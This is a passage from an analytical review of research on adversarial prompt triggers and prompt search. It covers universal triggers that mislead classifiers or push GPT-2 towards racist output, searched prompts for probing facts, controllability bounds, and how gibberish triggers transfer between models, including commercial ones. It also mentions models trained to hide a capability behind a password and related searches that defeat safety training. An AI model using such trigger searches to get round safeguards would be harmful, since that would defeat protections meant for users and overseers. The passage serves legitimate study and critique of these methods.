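$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

If the three labels are equally common and 90% of the hypotheses containing a word are contradictions, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 1/3, or 2.7, and the PMI is about 1. A word that appears equally often with every label has a PMI of 0.

When the researchers ranked all the words in SNLI by their PMI with contradiction, "nobody" came first. Most of the other triggers also ranked near the top for their target label, including "sleeps", "cats" and "nothing" for contradiction and "joyously" for neutral. Because these high ranks could be a coincidence, the researchers also skipped the search and took words with the highest PMI for contradiction. Putting "no", "tv" or "naked" in front of entailment hypotheses lowered one model's accuracy to 2.3%, 1.5%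 and 3.8% respectively. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers could pick effective triggers from word counts alone.

A successful trigger is weaker evidence that every error it causes is foolish. "Nobody" can change the meaning of a hypothesis, so a person who saw it in front of an otherwise true sentence might also hesitate to call the new sentence entailed. Errors caused by words like "tv" are harder to excuse.

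The researchers had a second explanation for why triggers rarely made a model predict entailment. Models tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and one fixed word cannot increase the overlap for every pair. This doesn't fully explain why models still classified so many contradiction pairs correctly, because a trigger could also have made them predict neutral. Words such as "sad" made one model label about 94% of entailment pairs neutral, but the words most effective at causing neutral predictions did so for only about a third of contradiction pairs.

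Word statistics explain much less about SQuAD triggers. Wallace and colleagues measured which words tend to appear within four tokens of the answer to each type of question. "Where" ranked at the top for "where" questions and "since" near the top for "when" questions, and both appear in triggers. But one "when" trigger also contained "bani" and "evergreen", which never appear near the answer to a "when" question. They then built triggers by drawing words at random from the top ten for each type, and kept the best of twenty attempts. These scored 29.1% for "when" and 19.9% for "where", hardly better than the false answer alone.

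In another test, the researchers cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and applied the same triggers. The success rate on "when" and "where" questions rose to 100%, meaning the model always answered with the date or place in the trigger rather than one from the paragraph. The rest of the question prevents this about half the time, so the triggers work partly by placing an answer of the right type where the model tends to select one.

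Wallace and colleagues call the GPT-2 trigger nonsensical, and no comparable test explained it. The trigger's success shows that the string has the effect, even beyond the thirty target sentences, but it does not reveal any particular pattern in GPT-2's training data.

### Triggers that draw out correct answers

Shin and colleagues wanted to know what a model had learned before anyone trained it for a particular task. The usual way to get good results on a task is fine-tuning, or further training the model's weights on labelled examples. A fine-tuned model's accuracy depends on both what it already knew and what it learned from those examples. Changing only the prompt seemed to avoid this problem.

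On SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, RoBERTa scored 91.4% with the best *AutoPrompt* trigger, compared with 85.2% with the handwritten prompt and 96.7% after fine-tuning. BERT gained more, rising from 63.2% to 82.3%, but it reached 93.5% after fine-tuning.

The trigger may not account for all of these gains. The handwritten prompt used one label word for each answer, "fantastic" and "terrible", whereas *AutoPrompt* could use up to five. For RoBERTa, extra label words added about ten points, which is more than the gap between the two prompts.

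The same researchers then turned to facts, using a benchmark called LAMA. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) to test whether a language model could serve as a database of facts. Shin and colleagues used 41 of its relations, such as "place of birth", with up to 1,000 facts for each. The model fills in the blank in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___" and scores a point if its most probable answer is correct.

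BERT got 31.1% right with the original handwritten prompts. Jiang and colleagues raised this to 34.1% with prompts taken from Wikipedia text or made by paraphrasing. *AutoPrompt* reached 43.3% with seven trigger tokens per relation, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than earlier work had estimated.

The average combines very different results for individual relations. For citizenship, the handwritten prompt "[person] is ___ citizen" scored zero, while the trigger "m³ badminton pieces internationally representing" scored about 46%. The handwritten prompt was easy to beat by a wide margin because it calls for an adjective such as "Danish", while the benchmark's answers are country names. For "is the capital of", where the natural wording is clear, the handwritten prompt scored 73.9% and the trigger 40.2%.

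### The lower-bound argument

Shin and colleagues describe prompting as giving "a lower bound on what the model 'knows'". A prompt does not change the model's weights, so if BERT correctly completes a sentence about Dante's birthplace, and the prompt says nothing about Dante beyond his name, the information must have come from BERT. A wrong answer is less informative, because a better prompt might have drawn out the right one. The model should therefore contain at least as many facts as it gets right with any given prompt, and a better prompt should only bring the estimate closer to the true number.

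BERT outscored RoBERTa, 45.2% to 40.0%, on a set of factual questions that suited both models' vocabularies. Shin and colleagues warned that this did not mean RoBERTa knew less, since the search may have found worse prompts for it.

The argument works well for a prompt that someone writes without looking at the answers, but a search for a prompt uses up to 1,000 correct answers for the same relation. None of those facts appears in the test. With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, choosing a five-token prompt conveys at most about 78 bits, which is far too few to list 1,000 birthplaces but enough to convey that the answer is usually "London".

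### Facts that a search can learn

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested whether this happens. Researchers had assumed that facts about some people don't help predict facts about others, so knowing that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born. For the test, Zhong and colleagues fitted two very simple predictors, without a language model, to the facts that *AutoPrompt* had used for its search.

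A baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation got 17.3% of LAMA right. In the benchmark's "continent" relation, 72% of the answers are "Antarctica", and 60% of the native languages are French. A second baseline, a Naive Bayes classifier, also uses the words in the subject's name. It can learn that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA, or that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It scored 24.6%, not far below the 31.1% that BERT scored with handwritten prompts.

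To test whether a prompt search can exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues gave BERT random weights and searched for prompts again. A random network contains no facts, so any correct answers must come from the data used in the search. *AutoPrompt* scored 0%. OptiPrompt, Zhong and colleagues' own soft-prompt method, scored about 20%, roughly the same as training all the random network's weights on the same data.

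*AutoPrompt*'s zero may not be reassuring, because it could just mean that searching for tokens is very hard in a random network. When only the embeddings were random, the search did find prompts that got some answers right. On the real BERT, Zhong and colleagues found six relations for which the *AutoPrompt* trigger produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. The trigger for "position held", which reads "explorers voting municipal ↔ consecrated", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

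Shin and colleagues banned proper nouns and correct answers from their triggers, but a trigger can still suggest an answer without containing it, as "consecrated" presumably does for "bishop". The trigger for occupations contains "politicians", and its top answer is "politician".

Natural prompts can also bias a model toward one answer. With the prompt "has the position of", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Adding "a" to the prompt raised this to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

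Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into easy and hard facts. They trained Naive Bayes, a partly randomised BERT and a fully randomised BERT on the search data, and called a fact easy if any of the three could predict it and hard if none could.

| Facts | Handwritten | Mined and paraphrased | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
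| Hard (23,493) | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

*AutoPrompt* beats the handwritten prompts by almost 27 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones. Most of the improvement that Shin and colleagues took for extra knowledge is therefore on facts that someone could guess from the search data. *AutoPrompt*'s overall score here is a little lower than in the original paper because this is the five-token version, tested with a slightly different vocabulary.

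The split between easy and hard facts is an imperfect test. BERT may know many of the easy facts, since the handwritten prompts got 41.5% of them right without any tuning. The hard set leaves out most facts whose answer is the favourite, so a prompt that pushes the model towards the favourite does badly there even when the model knows the correct answer. Tuning a prompt on skewed data can therefore hide knowledge as well as exaggerate it. For example, BERT put Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica with both the *AutoPrompt* and OptiPrompt prompts, but correctly answered "Europe" with a mined one.

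### Are the answers guesses?

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, also questioned the results for handwritten prompts. They built a second set of facts, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as LAMA, but made every answer within a relation equally common. With handwritten prompts, the larger version of BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

The model's answers had hardly adapted to the new questions. In WIKI-UNI, the five most common answers to a relation cover 7.8% of the facts on average, but the model's five most frequent answers made up 52% of its predictions. Cao and colleagues also replaced the subject with a blank, as in "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the model's predictions for the second blank correlated above 0.6 with those it made when the subject was included. They call this guided guessing, meaning that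 the prompt sets a range of likely answers and the subject only moderately shifts the choice.

They then measured the KL divergence between the answers suggested by a prompt without a subject and the correct answers in LAMA. Handwritten prompts had an average divergence of 12.27 and scored 30.4%, while *AutoPrompt*'s had a divergence of 10.27 and scored 40.4%. Mined prompts came between the two on both measures. Three averages cannot establish much. In one striking case, "used to work in" scored 11.0% as a prompt for where people worked, while "was born in" scored 40.3%. The second prompt is about where people were born, but the answers it suggests happen to match those in the benchmark much more closely.

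Cao and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that better prompts fit the benchmark's answers better but are no better at retrieving facts. Always giving the most common answer would score only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so a model that scores 16.5% must often be using the subject, through either knowledge or clues in the name. The drop from 30.4% on LAMA may also have occurred because some WIKI-UNI facts are too obscure for BERT to have read about. Cao and colleagues drew them at random from Wikidata, a large public database, whereas LAMA's facts come from a collection that pairs each fact with sentences stating it. A better fit to common answers also doesn't easily explain why OptiPrompt scored more than six points higher than *AutoPrompt* on the hard facts.

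*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists several related objections, including one from Poerner and colleagues, who noticed that BERT can guess a birthplace from an Italian-sounding name. *AutoPrompt*'s score fell from 42.2% to 31.3% when such names were removed from LAMA, though the handwritten prompts lost almost as much.

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) used many differently worded prompts for each fact and found that models held more knowledge than even the best single template brought out. This supports the original intuition that no single prompt reveals all of a model's knowledge, without relying on a searched trigger. The result needs to be corrected for lucky guesses, however, because the model gets many attempts at each question.

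The lower-bound argument therefore holds only in a weaker form. A prompt's score is evidence of knowledge to the extent that it exceeds what common answers, names that hint at the answer, and lucky guesses would produce. For a prompt found by search, that baseline must also include everything the search could have learned from its training data.

The objection is less serious for film reviews. Giving the same answer to every review would score about 50% on a balanced test, and a few tokens cannot contain the opinions expressed in thousands of sentences. RoBERTa probably could not reach 91% unless it already represented something close to sentiment. The random-network test would still be worth running on reviews, because Zhong and colleagues' tests covered only facts.

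### Checks for a new trigger

The easiest check is to remove the input, which takes a few extra runs of the model and no new data. If a trigger for birthplaces produces nearly the same distribution of answers with the person's name masked, the trigger determines most of the answers. Scoring an untuned natural prompt on the same questions is almost as easy. Any fact that this prompt gets right and the trigger gets wrong is a sign that the search has pushed the model towards a particular answer.

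To check whether a trigger succeeds by exploiting patterns in the search data, researchers can fit a class prior and a Naive Bayes classifier to that data, which takes seconds, and score the trigger on the examples that both baselines get wrong. A test set with equally common answers also guards against this problem, provided that its questions are no more obscure than the original ones.

Repeating the whole search on a network with random weights takes much more compute. A high score there is strong evidence against the claim that the trigger reveals what the model learned, but a low score does little to support it, as *AutoPrompt*'s zero showed. Randomising only the embeddings makes the search easier, so it is a stricter test.

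A trigger can also help by making clear what type of answer is wanted. Cao and colleagues tested for this effect with ten solved examples placed before each question, which raised accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%. They ranked the correct answer among candidates of the same type, such as cities, and found that its rank improved in 33% of cases, worsened in 31% and did not change in the rest. The examples had helped the model recognize that it should name a city, but not choose the right one. The same measurement would show whether a trigger like the one for citizenship does more than lead the model to name a country.

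When a task involves reading a passage, researchers can make the passage false to test whether the model relies on it. Shin and colleagues prompted BERT to extract answers from sentences that stated them, and it was 90.7% accurate. When they replaced each answer with a random one, for example changing an actor's birthplace from Yokohama to Yorkshire, accuracy fell to 56.4%, while an older system trained to extract facts from text stayed near 58%. They concluded that BERT had relied heavily on facts it had learned in training. The random replacements probably also made the answers less predictable, so some of the drop could have come from removing answers that BERT tends to favour.

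### Elicitation research since 2025

Recent work has mostly studied this question in fine-tuning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making a model more reliable at behaviours it could already reach, and creation as adding behaviours it could not. It notes that a higher score after training, by any method, does not show which of the two has happened. The same is true of a higher score after a prompt search.

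One way around the problem is to test elicitation methods on a model whose abilities are known. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested how well various methods could elicit it. If a method can't recover the hidden capability, its failure on another model is only weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. This test complements the one on a random network, which has no abilities to elicit, so a method that appears to find one there is teaching it. However, a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to recover than one that is just difficult to prompt for.

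Another approach measures how much new information the model needed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented in 2025, reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap it measured. So few parameters cannot hold a complicated skill, which suggests that the model already had most of it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, made this idea precise. They imagine sending the training labels one at a time to someone who has an identical copy of the model. A label costs few bits if the model already expects it and many if it comes as a surprise, and both copies train on each label after it arrives. The excess description length (EDL) is the total cost minus what the same number of labels would cost with the finished model:

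$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

Suppose 100 examples each have one of two labels, and an untrained model's loss is 1 bit per example. If the loss drops to 0.1 bits after two examples and stays there, the EDL is $2 \times 0.9 = 1.8$ bits. If it falls steadily from 1 to 0.1 over all 100 examples, the EDL is about 45 bits. Both models end with the same loss, but the first needed only a hint, while the second had to learn the task. If the labels are random, training doesn't help on new examples, so the loss stays at 1 bit and the EDL is zero. *Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, reports this difference in real models. It also reports that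 when a model already has the ability, a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of its best performance.

EDL would not catch every false positive in a trigger search. Donoway and colleagues define it for training that changes a model's weights, although one could treat the trigger's tokens as what is being trained. A search could then pick up from a few examples that most answers are "Antarctica". This takes very few bits and greatly improves the score, so it would look like elicitation even though the model had recalled nothing about the places it was asked about. Comparing the result with the simple predictors of Zhong and colleagues would reveal the false positive.

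*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it, which earlier debate had often conflated. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, such as the original text cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it can recall it however the question is phrased, including in reverse. By these definitions, a trigger that retrieves a fact is at most evidence of encoding, because it is a single context found by searching. Even that evidence depends on the context not giving the answer away. Cao and colleagues found that adding a relevant passage raised BERT's score by 29 points when the passage contained the answer and lowered it by 2 when it did not. When they masked the answer in the passages, BERT still scored about 5 points higher than with no passage, mainly because it could often infer the missing word from the rest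 of the text.

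## How few tokens are enough, and whether a trigger works on other models

A trigger's length and its effect on other models are evidence about why it works. A short trigger can hold less information from the search data. A trigger that works on several models probably relies on something they share, such as similar training text, rather than a quirk of one network.

### The length curve

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers of different lengths against their film-review classifier. Its accuracy on positive reviews was 86.2% without a trigger, 46% with a one-word trigger, 29.1% with three words and 13% with ten. A single word lowered accuracy by about 40 points, going from one word to three lowered it by about 17 more, and going from three to ten lowered it by about another 16.

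Adding more words therefore helps less and less. A longer trigger is also easier to notice, and it gives the search more room to fit the batch it was trained on. Longer triggers are harder to explain, too. Word counts were enough to explain why "nobody" works on its own, but explaining a ten-word trigger requires accounting for every word and how the words affect one another. A one-word trigger that works half the time may be more useful for studying a model than a ten-word trigger that nearly always works.

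The curve describes one classifier and one task, so it doesn't give a minimum trigger length for other cases. A single word reduced accuracy on entailment pairs almost to zero, whereas the GPT-2 trigger had six tokens.

### Prompting as a control problem

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, asked more generally how much of a model's output a few tokens can determine. They borrowed their terms from control theory, which studies how inputs can steer a system, such as an aircraft, into a desired state. Here the system is a left-to-right language model, its starting state $x_0$ is text that the experimenter can't change, and the control input $u$ is a prompt of at most $k$ tokens placed before that text.

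An output $y$ is reachable from $x_0$ if some prompt makes the model produce it immediately after the text. The model always picks its most probable token, so each prompt has one definite result. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains every output that a prompt of at most $k$ tokens can produce. Few models could be fully controllable in the strict sense, which requires every possible output to be reachable from every possible text. Bhargava and colleagues therefore defined a statistical version. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of text and output pairs if

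$$\Pr\{y \notin R^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon$$

A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if prompts of $k$ tokens fail for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pairs. For example, if ten tokens are enough for 97% of the pairs, the model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$.

To find how few tokens are enough, the researchers took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and chose a single token as the target for each. They started with one-token prompts, running the model on every token in the vocabulary. If the best one failed, they kept it and tried every token in front of it, repeating this up to a length of three tokens. For lengths of 4, 6, 8 and 10, they switched to greedy coordinate gradient, with 34 steps of 768 candidate swaps each. They stopped at the first prompt that worked.

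| Target token | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token from anywhere in the model's ranking | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is the least surprising, because a model often predicts the real next token without help. The second row is a harder test, though it used only 25 passages for the smaller models and 10 for Falcon-40b. In the third row, the model assigned very low probability to most of the target tokens, and the search still succeeded for nearly half of the 616 targets.

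Among the target tokens the search reached, a token's original rank had almost no relation to the prompt length needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer, so a low probability doesn't guarantee that an output is hard to produce. Part of the explanation may be that the model copies the target token from the prompt, since the published algorithms don't stop the search from putting it there. The researchers report no test that rules this out.

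Bhargava and colleagues also found that the logarithm of $\epsilon$ fell roughly linearly as $k$ rose, so each extra token removed about the same proportion of the remaining failures. The film-review curve flattens faster. Each extra word removed about 20% of the remaining accuracy between one and three words, but only about 11% between three and ten. One possible reason is that Bhargava and colleagues found a separate prompt for each passage, while a universal trigger has to work on all the reviews.

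All these percentages are lower bounds on the share of targets that a prompt can reach, because a search of only 34 steps may miss a prompt that works.

For an upper bound the researchers turned to mathematics. They studied a single self-attention layer, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output at each position is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and one from the prompt. The prompt's contribution can't exceed a limit that depends on its length and the layer's weights. Suppose the fixed text pushes the output away from the target by a distance $d$, measured at right angles to the target's direction. Bhargava and colleagues proved that no prompt of $k$ tokens can correct this if

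$$d > k\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the largest size that a prompt embedding may have. If $d = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, for example, the theorem rules out every prompt of up to seven tokens. It doesn't rule out eight, but it doesn't promise that eight will work either. The proof covers one layer without the nonlinear steps that follow it, so nobody can yet use it to calculate which answers a whole model is unable to give.

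Forcing one token also gives much less control than steering a whole answer. A prompt that makes a model begin with "Yes" doesn't determine the rest. To force a twenty-token sentence, a prompt has to make the model produce the right token twenty times in a row, while the text between the prompt and the next token keeps growing.

### Whole sentences as targets

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, tested this harder case. Their targets included 200 opening sentences from Wikipedia articles, 200 news headlines and 200 first sentences of corporate emails. For each target, they ran greedy coordinate gradient for 1,000 steps, starting from 20 exclamation marks. They used two sizes each of LLaMA2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, and Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained further on conversations shared by users. A prompt counted as successful only if the model's reply contained the exact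 target.

| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% |

The search succeeded much more often on short targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA2-7B. Above 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% on Vicuna and 10% on LLaMA2. The researchers suggest that the prompt mainly affects the first few tokens of the reply, after which the model relies more on what it has just written. One failure fits this explanation well. Given the target "Moskva is the second and final studio album by Russian pop group Glukoza", Vicuna reproduced the sentence as far as "Russian", then named a post-hardcore band called Glintshake. An exact-match score counts this as a complete failure, although the prompt had determined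 most of the sentence.

Lengthening the prompts from 20 to 30 tokens raised the success rate on LLaMA2-7B from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for headlines. Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful prompts, so a long trigger may not contain a shorter one that works. Finding a shorter trigger usually requires a new search at that length.

The second influence on difficulty was the target's perplexity, which is lower for text the model predicts more easily. The kinds of text with the lowest average perplexity were the easiest to produce, but there were only four collections of text, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend among individual sentences. Two further tests give better support for the link between perplexity and difficulty.

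In the first experiment, the targets were random strings of tokens, and fewer than 3% of attempts succeeded. Counting explains part of this failure. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 times as many 21-token strings as 20-token prompts. If the model always picks its most probable token, each prompt produces only one reply, so 20-token prompts can reach only a tiny fraction of longer random strings, however good the search is. The count doesn't rule out shorter random targets, so their failure must come from the model or the search.

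The second test used the same targets on two models. The researchers wrote 60 factual sentences about the Harry Potter books and tried to elicit them from LLaMA2-7B and from a version that others had trained to forget the books. The average perplexity of the sentences was 3.19 on the original model and 4.28 on the altered one, and the success rate fell from 66% to 36%. Because the sentences are the same for both models, this comparison is cleaner than the one between emails and encyclopaedia articles, but the extra training may have changed the model in other ways too.

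On average, about two of the 20 tokens in a prompt came from the target, and the number of shared tokens had no significant correlation with success, so triggers probably did not work by repeating much of the target. Some other tokens gave less direct hints, apparently because the model associates them with the source of the text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which never appeared in the targets, and prompts for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title".

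Cherepanova and Zou compared their successful gibberish prompts with a plain request, "Repeat this sentence:", followed by the target. On LLaMA2-7B, the average loss per token for Wikipedia sentences was 0.60 with the gibberish and 1.9 with the request. (They call these figures perplexities, but perplexity can't be lower than 1, so the figures are presumably its logarithm.) A loss of 0.60 corresponds to a typical token probability of 55%, and 1.9 to 15%. On Vicuna-7B, the request had the lower loss, 0.09 against 0.26. Chat models can repeat a sentence when simply asked to, so LLaMA2's result may partly reflect how it starts its replies. A model that tends to start with a pleasantry gives a low probability to a reply that starts with the target.

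These models date from 2023. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025) reports that newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, get more maths problems wrong when an irrelevant sentence is added. Any wrong answer counts, so this target is much looser than an exact sentence. The size of the effect depends on the starting error rate, since a doubling from 1% to 2% matters far less than one from 30% to 60%. The added sentence also needs to be compared with other irrelevant sentences, which might distract the model just as much.

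### Transfer between models trained on the same data

The 2019 triggers were the first that researchers tested systematically on other models. Wallace and colleagues searched for words that would mislead models judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used the averaged gradients of two models and left a third, built on ELMo, out of the search. The words lowered the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs by 90 points on average, slightly more than on the other two. All three models were trained on the same SNLI data, in which "nobody" appears almost only in pairs labeled as contradictions, and a weakness that comes from the data can be expected to transfer between models trained on it.

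The question-answering triggers transferred less well. The researchers found them on BiDAF and tested them on QANet, which has a different architecture, and on two BiDAF variants, one with ELMo embeddings and one that also reads words character by character. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered with the trigger's false answer, both when the full trigger was present and when the false answer appeared without the other words.

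| Model | "When": answer alone | "When": full trigger | "Where": answer alone | "Where": full trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (used in the search) | 28.6% | 44.0% | 16.9% | 46.7% |
| QANet | 19.2% | 20.8% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 26.5% | 31.4% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| BiDAF with characters | 7.7% | 18.0% | 0.2% | 9.4% |

On QANet, the "when" trigger still succeeded about a fifth of the time, but "january 2014" alone did almost as well. The words that the search had added raised the success rate by only 1.6 points, compared with 15 on BiDAF. Most of the trigger's success on QANet therefore came from the model's tendency to choose a date as the answer to a "when" question.

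Triggers made from words chosen by simple statistics transferred about as well as those from the gradient search. On the ELMo model, the best trigger for "where" questions made from words common near the answers succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the gradient-search trigger. The comparison somewhat favours the statistical triggers, since the researchers picked the best of twenty such triggers by average score over all the models.

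To improve transfer, the researchers searched again with two BiDAF models trained from different random starting points. The new "where" trigger was slightly less successful on the original BiDAF, at 42.9%, but success on the ELMo model rose from 5.9% to 30.7%. But with the new "when" trigger, success on the same ELMo model fell from 31.4% to 24.8%.

Removing words sometimes made a trigger work better on another model. On BiDAF, removing any single token from a trigger lowered its success rate. On the ELMo model, however, the shortened trigger "where new york where where where" reached 51.3%, compared with 30.7% for the full version, and a shortened "when" trigger reached 42.8%, higher than either full version. Some tokens that the search had added because they helped on BiDAF therefore reduced success on the ELMo model, a form of overfitting to the network rather than to the questions. The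 51.3% is not a pure measure of transfer, because the researchers chose which words to remove by querying the ELMo model.

One trigger, which added an inflammatory phrase to the paragraphs for "why" questions, worked better on another model even before it was shortened. It succeeded 31.6% of the time on BiDAF and 49.7% of the time on the ELMo model. The GPT-2 trigger also worked on a version of GPT-2 about three times as large. The larger model produced an explicitly racist statement in 58% of samples, compared with 63% for the model used in the search. Like the SNLI models, the two versions of GPT-2 were trained on the same text.

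### Fact-retrieval prompts on fifteen models

Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested transfer on a larger scale in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* They ran *AutoPrompt* on fifteen models to find five-token triggers for the 41 LAMA relations, then tried each model's triggers on all the others. The models included masked ones such as BERT, left-to-right ones such as GPT-2, and ones such as T5, in which one network processes the input and another generates the output. To make the scores comparable, they used only facts whose answers were in every model's vocabulary.

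Triggers usually worked best on the model they were found on. They transferred fairly well between sizes of the same model and less well between different types of model. The base version of BERT scored 50.1% with the triggers found on it, and the table shows how other models scored with the same triggers.

| Model tested | Handwritten prompts | BERT's triggers | The model's own triggers | Mixed BERT and T5 triggers |
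|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.8% | 47.0% | 49.5% | 40.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.4% | 32.3% | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| T5-large | 28.2% | 32.3% | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 13.7% | 14.4% | 18.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-2 | 7.2% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 10.2% |

On BERT-large, the model's own triggers gained 13.7 points over the handwritten prompts, and triggers borrowed from BERT-base gained 11.2, about 82% as much. This share was 45% on RoBERTa-base, 30% on T5-large and 13% on GPT-2 medium. On the smallest GPT-2, the borrowed triggers did worse than the handwritten prompts.

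The last column shows the remedy that Rakotonirina and colleagues proposed, which uses one model to suggest *AutoPrompt*'s candidate tokens and a different model to test them. With BERT-base suggesting and T5-large testing, the triggers did worse on the BERT models than those found with BERT alone, but better on the other twelve models. On T5-large, they even beat the triggers found with T5-large alone.

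The benefit of combining two models depended heavily on the pair. Triggers found with BERT and T5 together averaged 29.5% over all fifteen models, compared with 26.9% for triggers found with BERT alone. With BERT suggesting and GPT-2 medium testing, the average was 27.0%, almost the same as with BERT alone. With T5 suggesting and GPT-2 medium testing, it was 16.0%, lower than with either model alone.

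Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9% on these facts, the same as the average for BERT's triggers. The best mixture averaged 29.5%, but that figure includes BERT-base and T5-large, which took part in the search. Over the other thirteen models, the mixture averages 27.4% and BERT's triggers 24.7%. This is a small improvement, and it leaves the mixture about half a point above a method that uses no language model. Some models did much better than this, but the GPT-2 models did poorly with every kind of token prompt and lowered the average.

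The researchers looked for properties that might explain which triggers transfer. One was the share of real English words, since a search can join parts of words into strings such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may divide into different tokens. Real words made up 81.7% of BERT's triggers and 86.0% of the better mixture's. But the share was highest, at 88.6%, for the mixture of BERT and GPT-2, which transferred hardly better than BERT alone. The better mixture's triggers also depended a little less on word order and on their last token. Triggers from T5-large had these properties too, so the properties may have come from T5 without being the reason the mixture's triggers transferred better. The mixture's triggers resembled the handwritten prompts less than BERT's did, so resemblance to those prompts didn't explain their success.

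### Evil twins on commercial models

Melamed and colleagues tested transfer to models available only through a company's service. They entered 100 evil twins (garbled equivalents of natural prompts) found on Vicuna-7B into fourteen models. GPT-4 then rated how well each reply answered the original natural prompt, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (faithfully).

| Model | Replies with the top rating, out of 100 | Replies with the lowest rating |
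|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in the search) | 71 | 7 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 71 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

Vicuna-7B is the baseline because the twins came from that model. Only 71 of the 100 twins earned the top rating there, so with 62 earning it on GPT-4, little was lost in the transfer. The 75 on Gemini Pro isn't evidence that the twins worked better there, because a difference of four in a hundred could easily be chance. The commercial models gave more replies that missed the request completely than Vicuna-7B did.

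The judging is a weakness in this experiment, because GPT-4 rated its own replies along with the other models', and Melamed and colleagues report no check against human ratings. The question they asked GPT-4 was also a looser test than the KL divergence they used in the search, because a reply can answer the original request well and still differ greatly from what that model would normally have written.

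How the researchers built these twins may explain much of the transfer. Each search started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt, and fragments of ordinary language often survived. The twin for the question about soil still contains "aerate soil" and most of "two ways". A capable model could infer the request from such fragments, as it would from a badly misspelled message. The published comparison doesn't score the recognisable words on their own, so it can't show how much the remaining tokens contribute.

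A second experiment, which used neither the judge nor GPT-4's guesses, tested Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same order. For each of seven sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers started from arbitrary tokens and searched for a twin of each of 100 sentences. They then measured how much the KL divergence grew when they gave a twin to a model of another size. Twins transferred very well from large models to small ones, but less well from small to large.

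Rakotonirina and colleagues report a correlation of 0.6 between the size of the source model and the average drop in accuracy, which seems to be the opposite pattern. But their two largest models were both versions of GPT-2, on which *AutoPrompt* found poor triggers, so the result may have more to do with the type of model than its size. Comparing Pythia models isolates the effect of size better, but because they share their training data, the comparison is only weak evidence about transfer between different companies' models.

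Researchers have also used related searches to defeat models' safety training, with inconsistent transfer from one model to another.

### A protocol for testing a trigger

Someone with a new trigger can separate these effects with a fairly small set of tests.

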